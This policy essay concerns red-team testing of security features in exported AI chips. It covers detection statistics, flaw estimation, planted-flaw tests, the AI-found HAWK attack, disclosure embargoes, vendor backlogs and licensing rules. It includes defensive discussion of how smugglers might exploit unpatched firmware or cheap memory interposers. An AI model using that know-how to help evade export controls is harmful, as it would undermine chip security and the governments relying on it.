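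Some tests do produce results that officials can count. Suppose a red team tampers with 30 servers and inspectors detect all 30. If the inspectors' true miss rate is m, the chance that they detect every one of n attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

**m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 30 attempts this is 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

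| Attempts, all detected | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the inspectors miss one of the 30, the upper limit on their miss rate rises to about 15%. At a miss rate of 9.5%, a smuggler who tampered with 1,000 servers could expect about 95 to get through, even if inspectors examined every one.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of detection and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption quite holds if one technician makes all 30 attempts in the same way, because they then test little beyond that technician's method. A red team could try three methods ten times each, but then the miss rate for any one method could still be 26%. That higher figure matters because a real smuggler would use whichever method worked best. Testers should therefore look for the most promising method first and make most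 of their attempts with it.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Counting attempts doesn't work for firmware, where nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. Two independent teams can roughly estimate the number with a method biologists use to count wild animals. The biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many animals in a later catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds five-twelfths of all flaws. If its 10 flaws are five-twelfths of the total, the total is:

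**12 × 10 / 5 = 24**

Together the teams found 17 different flaws, so about 7 remain unseen. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated six versions of this method for software inspections. Chapman's correction for small samples performed best, and here it gives a total of about 23 flaws.

Small changes in the overlap have a large effect on the estimate. If the teams decided that two reports they had counted as the same flaw described different ones, the overlap would fall to 4, the estimated total would rise to 30 and the number unseen would rise from 7 to 12. The teams should therefore agree on what counts as the same flaw before they compare lists.

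The simple formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the firmware has 8 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. Each team has a 75% chance of finding each easy flaw, but for each hard flaw the first team has a 10% chance and the second about 7%. On average, the teams would find 12 and 10 flaws, with about 5 in common, as before. The formula would estimate that only 7 flaws remain unseen, but about 51 of the 68 would.

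Experiments with software have found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favourable, but they asked whether the estimate helps a manager decide when to inspect again, and found that using it works better than never inspecting again. That seems the right use for it here. Officials should keep looking because of the estimated 7 unseen flaws, and they shouldn't stop just because an estimate is zero.

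The teams also have to work independently, on the same firmware version and with the same scope. If both use the same AI model, they may report the same flaws because the model tends to detect those, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If one team studies the update code and the other the debug ports, they will have few flaws in common and the estimate will be too high. If they have none in common, the simple formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

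### Planting flaws to test the testers

If two teams both find nothing, there is no overlap between their findings to analyse. The government can still measure how good the teams are at finding flaws by planting some without telling them, a technique that software engineers call error seeding.

A small group outside the red team would work with the vendor to prepare altered firmware for a few sample chips. Old flaws that the vendor fixed without publishing are good candidates to reintroduce, since real programmers made those mistakes. Testers could spot published flaws by comparing firmware versions. The vendor must sign the altered firmware with a test key that ordinary chips reject. If it used its normal key, anyone with a leaked copy could use it to attack every chip of that model.

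If the team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, its detection rate is about 80%, though with so few flaws the true rate could be from 44% to 97%. If it also finds 4 real flaws, the best guess is that there are 5 real flaws in total.

The detection rate matters most when the team finds no real flaws. Suppose an official initially sees an even chance that the firmware contains one serious flaw. The table shows how far a clean report should reduce that estimate, assuming the real flaw is as hard to find as the planted ones.

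| Share of planted flaws found | Chance that a serious flaw remains after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 57% | 30% |
| 30% | 41% |

The middle row is a sensible starting point for a team whose detection rate nobody has measured. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average. A clean result from a team that finds only 30% of the planted flaws barely improves on the official's original guess, however many hours the team worked.

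Planted flaws are probably easier to find than the worst real ones, because somebody already knew about them, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. Organisers can reduce this problem by planting flaws of varying difficulty and reporting each group separately. Puschner and colleagues' exercise with altered chip designs shows why this helps, because inspectors missed alterations only on the newest chip.

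The organisers should keep a sealed list of the planted flaws. As soon as the team reports one, they should tell it that the flaw was planted, so that it doesn't waste weeks developing an attack on a flaw that no real chip has. They should also check at the end that every altered chip has been returned.

### Why a clean result ages

Even a skilled team's clean result can suddenly become outdated, as HAWK shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to be secure against quantum computers. Secure boot and attestation both depend on signatures, but HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard and nobody had deployed it. It had survived two years of expert review.

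In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. One researcher worked with the model, mostly advising on how to organise the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that HAWK relies on.

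Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not established whether anyone could. The model found one, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows how to use it to recover the key. For a version of HAWK with size n, the attacker repeatedly finds the shortest line between points in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions.

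For HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Its designers withdrew it.

The weakness could have been found earlier. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. All this makes the AI's achievement look less exceptional and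 the two years of review less reassuring. A chip feature that has gone five years without a published break may also have a weakness that known methods could find, particularly if few people have had the files or equipment to study it.

Anthropic's account also gives reason to doubt clean results from AI testers. Two copies of the model investigated the idea behind the HAWK attack, and one rejected it too early as infeasible. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model at first reported that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far from practical. A team that uses AI should therefore record what each model tried and when it stopped, and include the models in the planted-flaw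 test.

The programme also needs time to check positive results. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so anyone can confirm that it recovers a key. The AES attack is too large to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method the model had found in a week. An attack on a chip is usually more like the HAWK attack, because the team can demonstrate it on another chip.

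Attack-potential scores also go out of date, and ENISA expects to revise its tables as equipment becomes cheaper and easier to get. TEE.fail's cheap memory interposer moved such equipment from specialised to standard. An attack that depends on it loses 4 points, enough to take a score of 27 from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic. AI can similarly reduce the time and expertise an attack needs. Suppose a model cut the search in the invented firmware attack from three months to less than a week, and the group then needed only one expert to run the ion beam. The total would fall from 26 to 21, and an unchanged chip that had met the pass mark of 25 would now fail.

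## Repairing, disclosing and retesting

Once the team has rated an attack, officials must decide how to respond, and their options depend mainly on where the flaw is. A vendor can update the firmware on chips it has already sold, or revoke a stolen key. If neither would help, a government can change the conditions under which people use the chip, for instance by requiring a guarded building or refusing some export licences. Some flaws can't be fixed until the vendor makes a new chip.

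Documented cases give a rough idea of how long each remedy takes. Two entries below concern Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected almost all modern processors. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next, and an attacker could exploit those predictions to infer the contents of memory that the attacker should not have been able to read.

| Remedy | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
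| Firmware update | Supermicro's signature check | A year from first disclosure to effective fixes |
| Firmware and software updates | Spectre and Meltdown | About six months from report to publication, and some updates were faulty |
| Revoking keys | Estonia's identity cards (ROCA) | Two months after Estonia heard of the flaw, nine after Infineon did |
| New licence terms | US policy on H200-class chips | About five weeks from announcement to rule |
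| New housing | Tamper-responding enclosure for AI chips | One to three years, by estimate |
| New silicon | Meltdown | 22 months from report to Intel's first server processors with a hardware fix |

None of these repairs was to an AI accelerator, so a testing programme should record its own times from the start.

Estonia could revoke so many keys because its cards also supported a second type of signature, and cardholders could download new certificates for it. If an accelerator supported only one signature method, revoking the keys of every chip of that model would cut off all its honest owners.

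Flaws in start-up code are the hardest to repair. In 2018 researchers published one in the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch games console, and no update could remove it from consoles already sold. Nintendo later shipped corrected consoles, and hobbyists used serial numbers to identify the older ones. Smugglers could identify uncorrected AI chips in the same way, so a corrected model might make the uncorrected ones more valuable to them.

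A vendor may also decline to act. Intel treats attacks using the memory interposer that Chuang and colleagues built as out of scope, so a government can protect the processors now in use only through housing and licensing.

### One finding from report to publication

If the pilot's team discovers that a malformed message from the host makes an accelerator run unapproved firmware, the team should send the vendor a report within days. The report should list the affected chips and firmware versions and the steps to reproduce the attack.

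Other companies may have to act too. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Manion (2018) drew lessons from Spectre and Meltdown for the US Senate, based on work at the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle newly found flaws. The testimony recommends first notifying the companies that made the faulty component, then those that build it into their products and, in rare cases, the largest service providers. For an accelerator, that could mean Nvidia first, then server makers that distribute its firmware, then a few cloud companies.

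The next stage is the embargo, when everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Google's researchers gave the chipmakers a standard 90-day embargo for Spectre and Meltdown, according to Global News. It lasted about six months, and the news got out roughly a week before the planned date. Hints had been public since November, and Manion thought a case of that size was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo. A flaw in one vendor's firmware is easier to keep secret, so 90 days seems reasonable here and would end on 30 May. The vendor should draft its public warning in the first week in case of a leak.

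A rushed fix can introduce new faults. Some of Intel's updates for Spectre and Meltdown made computers unstable, and one of Microsoft's Windows 7 updates for the same flaws let any user take complete control of the machine. The red team should therefore receive the accelerator's patch by early May, repeat its attack and look for new mistakes in the changed code.

After a patch is released, the government needs proof that owners have installed it. Each chip can sign a fresh report of its firmware version, which is better evidence than download counts because one download can update thousands of chips or none. But altered firmware can report a false version, so these reports are reliable only if the firmware is measured by a part of the chip that the flaw doesn't affect, such as the root of trust. Otherwise, inspectors have to read the firmware directly from a random sample of chips. If 5%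 of a large fleet were unpatched, a sample of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one unpatched chip.

Disclosing a flaw is harder in export control than in ordinary software, because the owners who read the announcement include the likely attackers. On the day of the patch, the programme should publish which versions are affected and which security claim has failed, since customers need both. It could withhold the working attack method for another 60 days, but this gives only limited protection because an owner can work out much of the method from the patch. If no patch is possible, the programme should still announce that the claim is false, but it has little reason ever to publish the method.

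### When the owner doesn't want the patch

A smuggler who depends on a flaw can keep the chip offline and run the old firmware for years. The chip will still compute, but nobody can rely on its location replies, its attestation reports or any limit on its use.

Honest owners also have reasons to delay updates. The Spectre and Meltdown updates slowed busy servers, and Manion warned in testimony that some operators might have to buy more machines to compensate. Manion also advised against installing the updates on safety-critical systems without significant testing. An AI company could reasonably postpone an update until the end of a long training run. The rules therefore need a deadline that such a company can meet, perhaps 60 days, and a way to request more time.

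After the deadline, the vendor and its customers can make the old firmware less useful. Verifiers can reject reports from chips still running it, so that developers don't send their models to those chips. The vendor can require the new version before it provides new drivers or repairs, and whoever runs the location check can treat an outdated chip as missing and send an inspector. None of this affects an owner who needs nothing from outside. Expiring licences would affect that owner, but only if the chip had them before export and the flaw didn't let the owner bypass them.

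Officials should count chips that never get the patch as lacking the feature. If 3% of 100,000 exported chips stay on the old firmware, a reusable attack still unlocks 3,000 of them, more than the smuggler in the Malaysian case ordered.

### When testers find flaws faster than vendors fix them

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives companies and open-source developers access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and lists some of the results in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the security company VulnCheck's count of the entries as of 2 November:

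| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total** | **7,349** |

The ledger has 5,276 entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, and about 4% are marked fixed. Anthropic's full count of findings, most of them not yet in the ledger, was 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that this full count grew by nearly 12,000 in two months, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

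The ledger probably understates the repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that in September it listed 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Some large vendors have clearly sped up. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Even so, a large backlog of discovered flaws still awaits repair.

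Much of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that in October there were over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Whoever receives an unchecked report has to check it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of the 34 made public. Of those 25, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's model also tended to overrate severity. In Garrity's comparison of findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

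A chipmaker is better placed to fix flaws than a volunteer maintainer, because it has paid engineers and one patch can cover every chip of a model. But it has to test each fix on real hardware. If a red team confirmed 20 flaws a month and the chipmaker could fix only 12, the backlog would reach 96 after a year. The programme should therefore send the chipmaker only flaws that it has reproduced on a chip, starting with those that allow cheap, reusable attacks. The testing contract should state how many engineers the chipmaker will assign to repairs.

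The US government has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws found by AI, but a chip programme shouldn't count on it to clear the backlog of flaws. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government's promises for it are overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Who hears about a flaw first

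The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more it matters who knows about it. Intel learned of Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017 and told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. A Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known before publication, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Intel did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, until 3 January 2018, after the flaws had become public.

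iTnews' *Intel kept US infosec officials in the dark about chip flaws* reports that Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Intel also said that it had planned to tell the government before the leak, and that it had followed standard industry practice. These explanations are compatible if Intel meant to give officials only a few days' notice. The committee's chairman, Senator John Thune, called the delays a "big mistake".

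Vendors can fairly reply that they sell to many governments and would find it hard to justify warning only one. Governments also buy and regulate their products. Manion suggested that vendors tell the governments they trust to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence, and knew of no leaks by the US government's own coordination centres. A few days' notice is too little, though. Microsoft had a scheme that warned governments five days before disclosure, but Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days before the planned date. Several companies told the US government about variants found later more than a month in advance, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

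No public evidence shows that Beijing misused the early warning in 2017. Today, companies in the same position would be legally required to pass it on. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies doing business in China to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that this covers flaws in a company's own products and apparently also flaws it finds in other companies' code. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says the duty includes hardware. The 48-hour limit still applied in 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

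The ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers used more previously unknown flaws after the rules began, and it considered the rules a likely cause. But Cary and Del Rosso note that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend.

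These rules could defeat an embargo on a flaw in an AI chip. If a cloud company in China received an early warning, the state could have a way around an export control two days later, months before the patch. Nvidia also does business in China and may have the same duty to report. Before a testing programme sends its first report, it should get written legal advice from each vendor on whether the vendor has this duty. It should then wait until the patch is ready before warning companies that have to report to Beijing, even though this leaves their customers exposed for longer. Manion describes a precedent, in which coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo.

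### When the government would rather keep the flaw

The NSA's conflict of interest could also delay a repair, because the agency might want to use a flaw to read what a foreign data centre is doing. Officials settle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. A board from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then decides whether to disclose it. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or law enforcement. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it normally reconsiders that decision every year.

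Little is known about the results. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, 10 of them reconsidered from earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 flaws vendors had patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the government also didn't reveal how many flaws it kept secret.

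This process suits flaws that an intelligence agency finds through its own efforts. It is a poor fit for a programme that asks vendors for their source code, because a vendor that suspected the government of keeping the results would stop cooperating. The charter also makes exceptions for flaws that agreements with private or foreign partners restrict, so a testing contract could leave it unclear which rules apply. A separate rule for chip testing could say:

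- Testers report every flaw to the vendor within five working days, and no agency may hold one back for intelligence use.
- Until then, testers discuss the flaw only with programme staff and keep a log of who has seen it.
- The Secretary of Commerce may delay a report once, for up to 30 days, and must explain the delay to the congressional intelligence committees.
- The programme publishes yearly totals of the flaws it found, reported and delayed, and of those that vendors fixed.

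Intelligence officials could object that disclosing flaws gives up valuable access to a rival's computers. They would lose some access, but the NSA could still look for flaws with its own staff and take them through the existing process. Keeping a flaw in a location check secret would also leave export officials trusting a check that other agencies knew was broken.

Secrecy is probably becoming less valuable as well. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait. Some could instead be repeats within Anthropic's own scans, but 18 earlier findings had been patched before Anthropic reported them. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret now that AI is finding so many.

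### When to test again

The programme needs to test any repair to a chip, and other events should lead it to reopen the chip's overall result. It should agree on those events with the vendor in advance, because a vendor whose chip has passed has little reason to volunteer for another test.

| Event | What to repeat | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| New silicon revision | Fault-injection and side-channel tests, and a review of changed start-up code | Before export |
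| Major firmware release | Rollback and signature tests, and malformed messages to any changed code | 30 days |
| Published attack on a similar part | The same attack, adapted to this chip | First answer in 30 days |
| Much stronger AI model | A search of the existing firmware | 60 days |
| Theft of a signing key or design files | Tests of key replacement, and any claim that relied on secrecy | Start at once |
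| None of these for a year | A short test by a different team | Once a year |

The programme needs to define "similar", or the vendor and the testers will argue about it whenever a conference presents a new attack. One workable definition is any part with the same security processor, signature software, memory type or method of encrypting memory. Under that definition, the attacks on older DDR4 memory would not automatically have led to tests of DDR5 servers, but a shared weakness in memory encryption would. Annual tests are still worthwhile because attacks can improve on unchanged hardware, as they did with GPU memory, where later teams did far better against the same card.

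For small firmware updates, a review of the changes is enough unless the vendor has altered security code or can't explain a difference.

### What a result should mean for licences and purchases

The government can stop future shipments under an export licence but can't easily recover chips that are already abroad. If a company ships 5,000 chips a month and testers find a serious flaw in the ninth month, about 45,000 chips may be out of reach. Licences that depend on a security feature should therefore allow shipments in batches, perhaps every three months, and require a current test result before each batch.

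A pass should apply only to the claim, silicon revision and firmware version that the team tested, and should lapse after a year, or sooner if an agreed event occurs. If a retest is late because the government's laboratory is busy, a short extension would be fairer than stopping exports. If it is late because the vendor has refused to supply chips or files, exports should stop.

The response to a failed test should depend on the attack. If the attack is cheap, reusable and impossible to patch, the government should end any relaxation of export rules that relied on the feature. If a patch exists, shipments could resume with the new firmware once most of the owner's existing chips were verifiably running it. If the attack costs $20,000 per chip, the government might leave the rules unchanged for a buyer of 100 chips but lower the limit on chip exports to a country where smugglers are active.

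These penalties could encourage a vendor to hide flaws. To avoid that, the rule could leave a vendor's licences unchanged while it repairs a flaw it reported itself, provided it meets the deadline and nobody is exploiting the flaw. A vendor that conceals a known flaw should lose its licence.

Governments can ask for more when they buy chips. A contract can require security updates for the chip's whole working life, let testers choose units from delivered stock, and make the vendor replace chips with a serious flaw that no update can fix. China already requires suppliers of network products to provide security maintenance for a set or agreed period, according to Chambers. An American or European buyer could include a similar requirement in its next order without a new law.
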